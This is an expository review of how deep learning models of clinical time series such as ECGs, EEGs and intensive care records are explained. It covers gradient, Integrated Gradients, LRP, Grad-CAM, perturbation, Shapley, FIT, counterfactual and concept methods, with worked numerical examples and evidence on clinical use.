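# Explaining Deep Learning Models of Clinical Time Series: Visual Analytics and the Evidence on Safe Use

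## Clinical time series, deep models and the problem of explaining them

A clinical time series is a set of data about a patient ordered in time, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG) of the heart, an electroencephalogram (EEG) of the brain, blood pressure readings from an intensive care unit, or the diagnoses from ten years of hospital visits. Over the past decade, researchers have trained deep neural networks, models with many layers of adjustable numbers (weights) that learn patterns from examples, to read such data. The output is usually a single number, such as an 83% probability of heart failure, and a doctor cannot tell from that number which part of the data produced it. Researchers in explainable AI try to show what led a model to its prediction, and software can now easily attach an explanation to almost any prediction. Finding out whether the explanation helps a clinician use a good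 prediction and reject a bad one requires evidence about people as well as software.

### The data

The ECG is the most regular of these recordings. A technician places ten electrodes on the patient, six across the chest and four on the limbs, and the machine combines their voltages into twelve signals, called leads. Each lead shows the same heartbeat from a different angle. Leads V1 to V6 record it from the chest, and I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF record it from the limbs. Every normal beat repeats the same sequence of waves. The heights and durations in the table come from *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*, a review of cardiac signal analysis, except for the PR interval, whose range comes from *Computational Diagnostic Techniques for Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis*.

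| Part of the beat | What happens in the heart | Usual height | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | The upper chambers (atria) activate | 0.1–0.2 mV | 60–80 ms |
| PR interval | From the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, while the signal travels to the lower chambers | Flat after the P wave | 120–200 ms |
| QRS complex | The lower chambers (ventricles) activate | About 1 mV | 80–120 ms |
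| ST segment | The ventricles stay activated | Near zero | 100–120 ms |
| T wave | The ventricles recover | 0.1–0.3 mV | 120–160 ms |

The QRS complex, with the R-peak at its centre, is five to ten times as tall as the P wave, but height is a poor guide to diagnostic importance. Cardiologists diagnose atrioventricular block, a delay between the upper and lower chambers, from a PR interval that is too long, and ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, from an ST segment above or below the baseline in the chest leads. Of these three conditions, only bundle branch block, a conduction fault inside the ventricles, is diagnosed from the QRS complex itself, which widens and changes shape. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) take these regions from international guidelines in *Beyond Local Inspection*, and note a long-standing suspicion that common explanation methods favour the tall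 parts of the beat whatever the disease.

Much ECG research trains models on PTB-XL, a public collection of recordings. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) introduced the collection, with 21,837 ten-second recordings from 1989 to 1996. The current release (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022) drops 38 duplicates, leaving 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients. Each recording has twelve leads sampled 500 times a second, or 60,000 numbers in total. Each is labelled with one or more of 71 standard statements. Most of these statements are diagnoses, which fall into five broad classes: normal (9,514 recordings), myocardial infarction (5,469), ST/T change (5,235), conduction disturbance (4,898) and hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle (2,649).

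For about 31% of the recordings in PTB-XL, the ECG machine's software wrote the first report, and most of those reports lack complete documentation of a later human check. A network trained on the dataset therefore learns, in part, to agree with that software. For validation and testing, Wagner and colleagues set aside 20% of the data, in which a person had evaluated every record.

An EEG has no repeating template like the heartbeat. The usual scalp recording has 19 electrodes in the standard 10–20 layout, and each channel is a constantly changing voltage. Neurologists search it for seizures and for epileptiform discharges, brief abnormal bursts that also occur between seizures. *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* (Wang, Yuan and Jing, 2025) reports a detection rate for these discharges of 40–50% on a first routine EEG and 70–80%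 with a full day of monitoring, so a normal EEG cannot rule out epilepsy. The recordings are also long. SCORE-AI, a network for routine EEGs, takes recordings that average 33 minutes at 256 samples a second, or about 9.6 million numbers per patient.

Intensive care produces sparser data. Vital signs such as heart rate and temperature are recorded often and show trends, while laboratory results are available only when someone orders a test. *Mind the Missing* (2025) includes this difference in its model. Researchers commonly arrange such measurements in a grid of fixed time steps before giving them to a network. The grid in *Informative Missingness to Generate Irregular Clinical Time Series* (2026) has 13 laboratory values in four-hour steps over seven days, or 546 cells, and a second grid of the same size marks which cells hold a real measurement.

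That second grid is also informative, because a doctor who worries about a patient orders more tests. *Moving beyond the empty cell* cites an analysis of almost 25,000 intensive care patients in which Black and Hispanic patients had blood sugar tests 6% and 11% more often than White patients, after adjustment for how ill they were. So a network can learn from the doctor's concern as well as from the patient's blood sugar level. If an explanation gives "glucose" as the reason for a prediction, the reader still does not know which of the two the network used.

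The coarsest clinical time series is the sequence of visits in an electronic health record. Each visit adds a set of codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, and the next visit may come a week or five years later. MIMIC, from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, is the main public source of both intensive care and visit data. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its contents. Many studies still use the older MIMIC-III, which covers over 40,000 patients. The current release of MIMIC-IV (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) covers 364,627 people, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2022. Trained staff assign up to 39 diagnosis codes per stay for billing, and Johnson and colleagues warn against treating the order of the codes as a ranking of importance.

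### How networks read a signal

*Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveys the three most common designs. One of these, the convolutional network, slides short filters along the signal. Each filter is a row of weights that the network multiplies with the stretch of signal beneath it, and the result is large wherever the signal has the shape the filter has learned, such as a steep upstroke. Later layers filter the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to longer patterns.

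A recurrent network reads one time step after another and carries a memory forward. At step t it computes

h(t) = σ(W₁ x(t) + W₂ h(t−1) + b)

where x(t) is the new measurement, h(t−1) is the memory from the step before, W₁, W₂ and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that keeps the result within bounds. Simple recurrent networks learn poorly from events many steps back. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) therefore adds gates, learned values between 0 and 1 that set how much new input to store, how much old memory to erase and how much to pass on.

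A transformer compares every time step with every other. For each step, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The match between one step's query and another step's key sets a weight, and the new representation of a step is the weighted average of all the values. A blood pressure reading from hour 2 can therefore directly affect the representation of hour 40. This operation, called attention, ignores order, so designers have to add the position of each step to the input. The computation required also grows with the square of the sequence length, which is a serious problem for an EEG with half a million time steps.

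Any of these designs can classify or forecast. Classification assigns a recording to a category. For example, a seizure detector labels each few seconds of EEG as seizure or no seizure. Forecasting predicts a later value or event, such as whether a seizure is coming, from EEG recorded before it starts. A neurologist can check the explanation of a detection by comparing the highlighted stretch of EEG with the visible seizure, but with a forecast there may be nothing visible yet to compare it with.

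Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is a poor measure of such networks when the disease is rare. A better one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) describes a well-known convolutional network from 2019 that detects a weak left ventricle from an ordinary ECG, which human readers cannot do. A ventricle counted as weak if it pumped out 35% or less of its blood per beat. The network's AUROC was 0.93. At the chosen cut-off, it flagged 86.3% of patients with the condition (sensitivity) and cleared 85.7% of those without it (specificity).

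Suppose a clinic applies that network to 10,000 people, 2% of whom have the condition. It flags about 173 of the 200 patients who are ill and about 1,400 people who are not, so only one alarm in nine is correct. Its accuracy is 86%, while a program that always outputs "no" would reach 98%. A network can have a high AUROC and still produce these results. Clinicians then have to sort the true alarms from the false ones, and a good explanation should help them do that.

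### What counts as an explanation

The most common form of explanation is an attribution, a score for how much each input value (a time point in a lead, or a laboratory result) contributed to the prediction. Colouring the signal by these scores produces a saliency map. Most attributions are post-hoc, meaning that software computes them after training for a network that was not designed to be interpretable. The alternative is built-in interpretability, where the steps shown to the user are the steps the model uses to reach its output. For example, a network might first estimate concepts such as the length of the PR interval, then classify from those estimates alone. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026) describe two drawbacks of this approach in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring*. It needs training data labelled for every concept,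 and it can reduce performance because the final step receives no information that the concepts leave out.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation describes one prediction for one patient, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across a population. A saliency map is local, and a hundred plausible maps picked by hand are weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

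Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what a medical expert would expect. People often confuse the two. If a hospital recorded its sickest patients on one portable machine with a faint electrical hum, a network might learn to predict severe illness from the hum. A faithful saliency map would highlight the hum along the whole trace, which would look absurd to a cardiologist but reveal the fault. A map that highlighted the ST segment would look plausible but hide the fault.

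Visual analytics is software that combines computation with linked, interactive displays so that a person can explore data and a model's behaviour together. A doctor might select a group of patients in one panel and see the other panels update for that group, or change a laboratory value and see how the predicted risk changes.

### Why signals are harder than photographs

Explanation methods were first developed on images, where anyone can check the result. Anyone can judge a saliency map that highlights a cat's ears, but judging one that highlights 80 milliseconds of lead V4 takes training in ECGs. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, regard the ECG as the favourable case because cardiologists agree on patterns that are visible in the trace. Many other raw signals look like noise even to specialists.

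The meaning of a time point also depends largely on its relation to other points. A prolonged PR interval is an unusually long gap between two events, and every sample inside it may be normal. Right bundle branch block is visible in leads V1 and V6 together. Kuschel and colleagues argue that a saliency map shows where the important region is, but not why it matters or whether two coloured regions count separately or only in combination. Sometimes the important feature has no specific location in time. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, give the example of a dominant frequency, which runs through the entire signal. Peter and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that distinguishes male from female speakers. Attributions over the sound wave were scattered across its peaks, whereas attributions over frequencies fell on the known pitch ranges of men's and women's voices.

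Another difficulty is representing the absence of a feature. Many methods score an input by comparing it with a baseline that is supposed to lack the feature. For photographs, the baseline is usually a black image, but Rezaei and Liu observe that time series have no clear equivalent. In an ECG, for example, a flat line is very informative because it is the tracing of a heart that has stopped. Hospital records have a related problem because software fills the empty cells of the grid, often by repeating the last known value, and a method may then attribute a prediction to a value that was never measured.

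### What people claim for explanations

Four claims recur in this literature, often in the same sentence. The first is that explanations expose errors in the model, such as the humming machine above; Gumpfer and colleagues describe post-hoc methods as a primary tool for auditing models. The second is that explanations increase trust. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022), a survey, accepts that users may rely more on a model that focuses on well-known parts of the signal, but doubts the value of that trust where even experts struggle to read the signal. The other two claims are more ambitious and concern what clinicians do. Explanations are supposed to improve decisions beyond what the prediction alone achieves, and to block bad advice by countering automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Article 14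 of the EU's AI Act reflects a similar hope in requiring human oversight of high-risk systems, and Peter and colleagues cite it as a reason to want reliable explanations. Increasing trust can conflict with protecting against bad advice, because an explanation that makes every prediction more convincing also makes the wrong ones more dangerous.

Each claim needs its own kind of study. To learn whether explanations expose model errors, researchers can plant a known fault in a network and test whether people find it with the explanation and miss it without. Computational tests of faithfulness should come first, because an unfaithful explanation can reveal a fault only by luck. Interviews and surveys can measure trust, but more trust is an improvement only if it tracks the model's correctness. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers need a controlled experiment with three groups: clinicians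 alone, clinicians with the prediction, and clinicians with the prediction and its explanation. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the explanation, which a trial that varies only whether clinicians see the model's output cannot do. To study the effect of bad advice, researchers can deliberately include wrong predictions and count how often clinicians follow them with and without an explanation. People in a laboratory have time and know they are being watched, so researchers also need to observe clinicians on the ward to learn whether any benefit persists there.

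## How explanations of time-series predictions are computed

A model with two inputs is enough to show why explanation methods disagree. Suppose it reads the height of the R-peak and the level of the ST segment from one heartbeat, both in millivolts, and adds them with fixed weights:

S = 0.2 × R + 1.0 × ST

For a patient with an R-peak of 1.5 mV and an ST value of 0.1 mV, the score is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. Although the model is fully visible, some standard methods assign 75% of the result to the R-peak and others only 17%. The methods can differ without any of them containing an error because "How much did this value matter?" has several meanings, and each formula uses one of them.

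In the formulas below, S is the output being explained, usually the number a network computes just before converting it to a probability. Each x_i is one input value, such as the voltage in lead V4 at one moment. The network in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2022) reads 4,096 samples from each of 12 leads, so an explanation of one prediction has 49,152 scores. All the methods here are post-hoc, unlike the attention weights in a model such as RETAIN or the stored examples in a prototype network, which are parts of the model itself.

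### Gradients

The gradient, ∂S/∂x_i, is the rate at which the score changes when x_i changes slightly and every other value stays the same. One backward pass through the network, the same routine used in training, gives the gradients for all inputs at once. The simplest saliency map plots the absolute value |∂S/∂x_i|, which Zhao and colleagues give as the basic measure of importance for time series. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) object in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the absolute value hides the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

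In the two-input model, the gradient is 0.2 for the R-peak and 1.0 for the ST value. These values describe the model's sensitivity to each input and are the same for every patient, because they do not depend on the measurements. In a deep network, the gradient varies from patient to patient and can vanish even for an input that drove the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although x alone raised the output to 1. Similarly, an ECG network that is already certain of ischaemia at an ST elevation of 0.3 mV could have a gradient near zero for ST elevation at 0.5 mV, even though ST elevation triggered the alarm.

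Raw gradient maps also look noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) considers two explanations: the maps may be faithful descriptions of an erratic function, or the raw gradient may be a poor stand-in for importance. The SmoothGrad method adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) Σ_k ∂S/∂x_i, computed at x + noise_k

The user chooses the noise level. Noise of 0.1 mV barely alters an R-peak but is as large as a small P wave, so a level that stabilizes the map in one part of the beat can obscure the signal in another. VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but reports the variance of the gradients instead of their mean.

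Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a measure of contribution:

gradient × input_i = x_i × ∂S/∂x_i

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) derives this as the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around zero, so it approximates the difference between the scores for this input and for an all-zero input. The approximation ignores interactions between inputs. The two-input model has none, and the result is exact, with 0.30 for the R-peak and 0.10 for the ST value.

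The multiplication also ties the size of the attribution to the size of the signal. A tall wave receives a large attribution even when the network is only mildly sensitive to it, and a sample at exactly 0 mV always receives zero. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) describes the same effect in photographs, where dark areas are not highlighted even if they matter for the class. Gumpfer and colleagues regard the effect as a distortion in ECGs. In the two-input model, however, the R-peak does supply 0.30 of the 0.40, so a map that follows amplitude can correctly show what raised the output from zero. But it is a poor account of what is abnormal about this patient, which is what a cardiologist usually wants to know.

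The SIGN variant keeps only the direction of the input:

gradient × sign_i = sign(x_i) × ∂S/∂x_i

where the sign is +1 for a positive voltage and −1 for a negative one. Lee and Chang (2021), in *Attribution Mask*, proposed this formula for images. Their accuracy figures of 99.8% and above say little about its quality as an explanation, because they computed each mask from the correct label and then fed the masked image back to the network. Gumpfer and colleagues apply the idea to ECGs, and combine it with SmoothGrad and with layer-wise relevance propagation. The name stands for "Sign-based Improvement of Gradient-based explaNations", according to PyPI's *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations*.

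For the patient above, gradient × sign gives 0.2 and 1.0, the same as the gradient, because both voltages are positive. The two methods differ when a voltage is negative. Suppose a network detects ST depression with a weight of −1.0 on the ST value, and the patient's ST value is −0.1 mV. The gradient is −1.0, which a reader could mistake for evidence against the disease. Gradient × sign gives +1.0, which correctly marks the depressed segment as evidence for the disease. However, the result depends on where zero lies, so a drift of 0.02 mV in the recording can move a nearly flat segment across zero and reverse its colour on the map.

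### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Integrated Gradients replaces the single gradient at the patient's own recording with an average over many recordings. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x, and average the gradient along it:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The network receives the baseline at α = 0, the patient's recording at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. Averaging the gradients along this path fixes the failure on the flat function, because the path from 0 to 2 crosses the stretch where f was still rising, so x receives its full score of 1. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend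 checking that the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), which takes almost no computation. If the sum differs, more points are needed.

In the two-input model the gradients are constant, so each input's attribution is its weight times its difference from the baseline. With a flat line as the baseline, the attributions are 0.30 for the R-peak and 0.10 for the ST value. With a normal beat as the baseline (R-peak 1.4 mV, ST value 0 mV), they are 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the R-peak and 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 for the ST value.

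| Method | R-peak | ST value | R-peak's share | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.2 | 1.0 | 17% | Change in the score per extra millivolt |
| Gradient × input | 0.30 | 0.10 | 75% | Contribution counted from zero |
| Gradient × sign | 0.2 | 1.0 | 17% | Sensitivity, positive where the voltage's direction raises the score |
| Integrated Gradients, flat line | 0.30 | 0.10 | 75% | Difference from a flat line |
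| Integrated Gradients, normal beat | 0.02 | 0.10 | 17% | Difference from a normal beat |

The 17% in the last row is a coincidence. This patient's R-peak and ST value are both exactly 0.1 mV above the chosen normal beat, so the attributions have the same ratio as the weights. If the chosen normal R-peak were 1.0 mV, both attributions would be 0.10, even though the patient, model and method would be the same.

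The baseline also determines whether an explanation can show the effect of a missing feature. A third input to the model could be the height of the P wave, with a weight of −1.0, so that a visible P wave lowers the score for atrial fibrillation (a rhythm in which the P wave disappears). In a patient without a P wave, this input is 0 mV, and both gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a flat-line baseline give it an attribution of zero. With a normal P wave of 0.15 mV as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives −1.0 × (0 − 0.15) = +0.15, so the explanation shows that the missing wave raised the score.

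Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A flat line is an awkward choice for an ECG because it is also the tracing of a stopped heart. A normal beat can cause a different problem when it is blended with the patient's signal along the path. If their R-peaks fall at different moments, the halfway blend has two half-height peaks, which no heart produces, and the attribution then depends on how the network responds to unrealistic input. With hospital records, the choice of baseline is easy to miss. Researchers commonly rescale each laboratory value so that its average is zero, which makes an all-zero baseline stand for the average patient in the training data, who in intensive care is seriously ill.

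### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then among the neurons of the layer below that, until it reaches the input. Let z_ij = x_i w_ij be what neuron i sends to neuron j, and let z_j be the total that neuron j receives, including its constant term (the bias). The ε-rule is

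R_i = Σ_j [ z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] × R_j

Each neuron distributes its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what it received from each. The small number ε prevents division by a total close to zero. In the two-input model, the single output neuron has R = 0.40 and receives 0.30 and 0.10. With ε = 0, the rule returns those two numbers. With ε = 0.1, it returns 0.24 and 0.08, so a fifth of the score is lost. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that in real networks the value of ε is somewhat arbitrary, and that ε damps an explanation most where the totals are small.

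Ancona and colleagues prove that the ε-rule gives the same result as gradient × input when ε is negligible and the network's only non-linear steps are ReLUs. It therefore has the same implicit baseline of zero, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes, and also tends to give tall waves high scores. Another version, the αβ-rule, handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them differently. DeepLIFT also works backwards layer by layer, but it divides up the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a reference input that the user supplies.

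These rules can depend on how someone wired the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g produce the same output for every input, and both output 1 at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1. If LRP assigns no relevance to the constant −1, the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5 in f but 2 and −1 in g. A hospital that retrained a model could therefore see different heatmaps for the same patient, even if the new model behaved identically. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The ε-rule above, which includes the constant, gives 3 and −1 for both. These add up to 2 rather than 1 because the constant receives the remaining −1.

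Grad-CAM stops partway back. It uses the last convolutional layer, where each filter k has an activation A_k(u) at every position u along the shortened signal. For a one-dimensional signal with U positions, the steps are

a_k = (1/U) Σ_u ∂S/∂A_k(u)

L(u) = max(0, Σ_k a_k A_k(u))

The first line averages each filter's gradient over time to get its weight. The second adds up the weighted activations and sets negative totals to zero, so evidence against the class never appears. Software then stretches L to the length of the original recording. If the network has condensed ten seconds of ECG to 40 positions, each covers 250 ms, more than twice the length of a normal QRS complex. If the first filters span all twelve leads, Grad-CAM gives one curve for the whole ECG and cannot show which lead mattered. Smooth, broad highlights may still do well in practice, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods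 for Electrocardiogram* (2022) ranks Grad-CAM first of eleven methods on two kinds of premature beat. ECG software also uses two variants. Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients differently at each position, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched map by a finer one that passes back only positive signals.

Jang and Jo (2026) ran six explanation methods on one ECG and one network for atrial fibrillation in *ExECG*. The plain saliency map, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM all highlighted the region of the P wave, while Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++ highlighted other parts. Jang and Jo interpret the agreement among the four as a sign that the network relies on the P wave. They may be right, but all four methods use gradients of the same network at or near the same input, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent tests would be.

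### Removing parts of the signal

Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion replaces one value, or one stretch of signal, with a reference r and records the drop in the score:

occlusion_i = S(x) − S(x with x_i replaced by r)

In the two-input model with r = 0, occlusion again gives 0.30 and 0.10. Ancona and colleagues show that the size of the removed patch can completely change the explanation, and that the method is slow because every patch needs its own run through the network. Occlusion also fails when evidence is redundant. If ten beats in a recording show the same abnormality, removing one hardly changes the score because the other nine remain, so every beat looks unimportant.

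The choice of the replacement value r matters as much as the choice of baseline does for Integrated Gradients. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) compares a version of the method that draws r from a uniform distribution with its own variant, which draws r from values recorded for the same feature. Each recorded value is possible on its own but can still form an impossible combination with the others, such as a resting heart rate in a patient whose other readings show severe shock.

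LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the input, rather than removing one piece at a time, and records the network's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with redundancy by testing each piece in every possible company. For time series, researchers cut the recording into n windows and treat each as a player. Let v(A) be the score when the network receives the windows in the set A and reference values everywhere else. The Shapley value of window w is

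φ_w = Σ_A [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {w}) − v(A) ]

where the sum covers every set A that leaves out w. The formula is the average gain from adding w, taken over all orders in which one could add the windows. Windows are what make the calculation feasible. Twenty half-second windows in a ten-second ECG have about a million subsets. Treating each lead separately gives 240 windows, and software then has to estimate the average from a random sample. KernelSHAP estimates it by fitting a weighted linear model. GradSHAP and DeepSHAP use gradients and DeepLIFT respectively, with a set of reference recordings in place of one baseline. Wider windows make the estimate cheaper, but a window that contains both the QRS complex and the ST segment gets a single score for the two.

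An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how Shapley values and Integrated Gradients differ. Let the score be the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), as in a network that responds only when it finds an abnormality in both of two leads. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the full score of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value is ½ for each input, since the score is zero when only one is present. Occlusion gives 1 to each, because removing either one reduces the score to zero, so its attributions add up to twice the score. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their result to the Shapley one is "somewhat subjective".

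A learned mask turns the search for important parts into an optimisation problem. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for every feature i at every time t, where 1 keeps the measurement and 0 replaces it with a reference, such as a local average of the signal. The blended input is x̃ = m·x + (1 − m)·r, and software adjusts m step by step to minimise

[S(x) − S(x̃)]² + λ Σ m_i,t + γ Σ |m_i,t+1 − m_i,t|

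The first term keeps the prediction close to the original, the second penalises a large mask, and the third penalises a mask that changes from moment to moment. The result is a small set of stretches of the signal that suffice for the prediction. Other sets may also suffice, so with ten similar beats, the optimiser may keep the third in one run and the seventh in the next. The user picks λ and γ, which largely determine how much of the signal is coloured.

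### Scoring new observations as they arrive

An intensive care model typically updates its prediction every hour, and a doctor may care most about why the risk has just changed. FIT (Feature Importance in Time), the method of Tonekaboni and colleagues, addresses this directly. Let p_t be the predicted distribution over outcomes given everything up to time t, and let p_{t−1} be the prediction one step earlier. Let p_S be the prediction given the past plus only a chosen subset S of the new measurements. The score is

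I(S, t) = KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) − KL(p_t ‖ p_S)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term is the total shift in the prediction between the two steps. The second is the part of the shift that S does not explain.

Suppose the predicted risk of death rises from 10% to 40% in one hour, after new readings of lactate, heart rate and temperature. The total shift is 0.311. If the past data plus the new lactate value give a risk of 35%, the unexplained part is 0.005 and lactate scores the difference, 0.306. If adding only the new heart rate to the past data leaves the risk at 10%, heart rate scores zero. If adding only the new temperature lowers the risk to 5%, the unexplained part grows to 0.556 and temperature scores −0.245. A measurement that explains a fall in risk also scores positively, so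 a display of FIT scores has to show the direction of the change separately.

p_S is difficult to compute because the network needs a complete set of measurements. Tonekaboni and colleagues train a second network, a generator, to predict the next measurements from the patient's history. For each subset S, they fix the measurements in S at their true values, draw many plausible sets of the others from the generator, run the model on each, and average the predictions. A lactate value is thus paired with heart rates that are likely for this patient given that value, instead of with a zero or another patient's heart rate. The method can also score a group of measurements together, which helps when changes in two vital signs matter only in combination. However, the scores also depend on the generator, so they will be wrong if it is wrong about what usually accompanies a high lactate.

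### Frequencies

Because a dominant frequency has no single place in time, Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Time is Not Enough*, move the explanation into a space where rhythms have a location. They cut the signal into short overlapping segments and compute the strength of each frequency in each segment, using the short-time Fourier transform:

Z[m, k] = Σ_n x[n + mH] · w[n] · e^(−2πikn/N)

In this formula, m indexes the segments, k indexes the frequencies, H is the step from one segment to the next, N is the segment length, and w fades each segment in and out. Chung and colleagues then alter patches of Z, convert the result back to an ordinary signal with the inverse transform, and feed that signal to the unchanged network. They measure a patch's importance by how much the network's output changes. They can use any perturbation method to make the alterations, and they add methods of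 their own that delete patches from the original, insert them into an artificial background signal, or combine the two results.

Converting the signal to frequencies and back must not in itself change the signal, or the network may react to the conversion. Chung and colleagues therefore require segments that overlap by half, the same fading window in both directions, and the phase of each frequency as well as its strength. Shorter segments locate events more precisely but separate frequencies less finely. For an EEG with 256 samples a second, one-second segments separate frequencies 1 Hz apart, while quarter-second segments separate only frequencies 4 Hz apart. Removing a band can also create new features. For example, a sharp epileptic spike without its high frequencies has ripples on both sides, and the network may respond to those.

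Gradient methods can also work in the frequency domain if the inverse transform is placed in front of the network as a fixed first layer and gradients are computed with respect to the frequency coefficients. Because the transform is linear, the gradient × input scores have the same total in both domains but are distributed differently.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an altered version of the input that gives a different prediction. The optimisation approach searches for an input x′ that brings the score to a target s* while staying close to the original:

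minimise λ [S(x′) − s*]² + d(x, x′)

where d measures the distance between the two signals. In the two-input model, suppose the target is a score of 0.30 instead of 0.40. If d is the ordinary straight-line distance, the smallest change lowers the R-peak by 0.019 mV and the ST value by 0.096 mV. If d is the sum of the absolute changes, the best solution leaves the R-peak alone and lowers the ST value by 0.10 mV. The second version is much easier for a doctor to read, and it comes entirely from the choice of d.

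With a deep network, this search often finds tiny, scattered changes that flip the prediction but that no cardiologist would notice, a problem Ancona and colleagues note in connection with adversarial examples. Such changes show a real weakness of the network, but they do not identify any clinical feature. A generative network G, trained on real recordings, restricts the search to realistic signals. It turns a short list of numbers z into an ECG, and the search changes z instead of the individual voltages.

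Jang and Jo applied a generator of this kind to an ECG that their network had given a 0.0005 probability of atrial fibrillation. The counterfactual raised the probability to 0.7712. Its P waves were fainter and its heartbeats irregularly spaced, both textbook signs of the condition. Its peaks also varied in height, which Jang and Jo do not attribute to atrial fibrillation. The textbook signs may partly reflect the generator, which has learned from real recordings that fading P waves and irregular beats occur together, so moving z in that direction changes both even if the classifier uses only one. To find out which one it uses, one would have to make each change separately and rerun the classifier.

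### Concepts

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) uses ideas with names, such as "bradycardia" (a slow heart rate), in place of time points. The user collects recordings that show the concept and others that do not. Software passes both sets through the network and records the activations f_l(x) at a chosen layer l. It then trains a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary, v_C, points towards the concept. For each recording x, the sensitivity is

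D_C(x) = ∇h(f_l(x)) · v_C

where h is the rest of the network, from layer l to the output. A positive value means that a small step towards the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of recordings of the class with a positive D_C. It describes the model across a group of patients and says nothing about how strong the influence is: 100% of patients with a minute positive sensitivity give a score of 1.

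Researchers repeat the procedure with different comparison sets to distinguish a real concept from a random direction. Jang and Jo treat 0.5 as chance. In their atrial fibrillation network, the concept "atrial fibrillation" scored above 0.5 in every layer, "sinus rhythm" (the normal rhythm) scored lower, and "bradycardia" and "T-wave abnormal" stayed close to 0.5. The atrial fibrillation result is almost guaranteed, since a network trained to detect the condition should respond to examples of it. The near-chance score for bradycardia is more useful, because a detector that relied on heart rate instead of rhythm might have produced a different score.

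### What the axioms guarantee

Because no one can look up the correct attribution for a real network, Sundararajan and colleagues began with properties that any good method should have, and called them axioms. The main ones are these:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), the change in output from the baseline.
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one value and the outputs differ, that value gets a non-zero score.
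- **Dummy:** an input that the function ignores gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Completeness implies sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a proof that only methods that follow a path from baseline to input always satisfy the remaining axioms, and show that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs equally. If averaging over several paths is allowed, Shapley values also treat them equally. This is a strong reason to prefer Integrated Gradients to a method that breaks these axioms.

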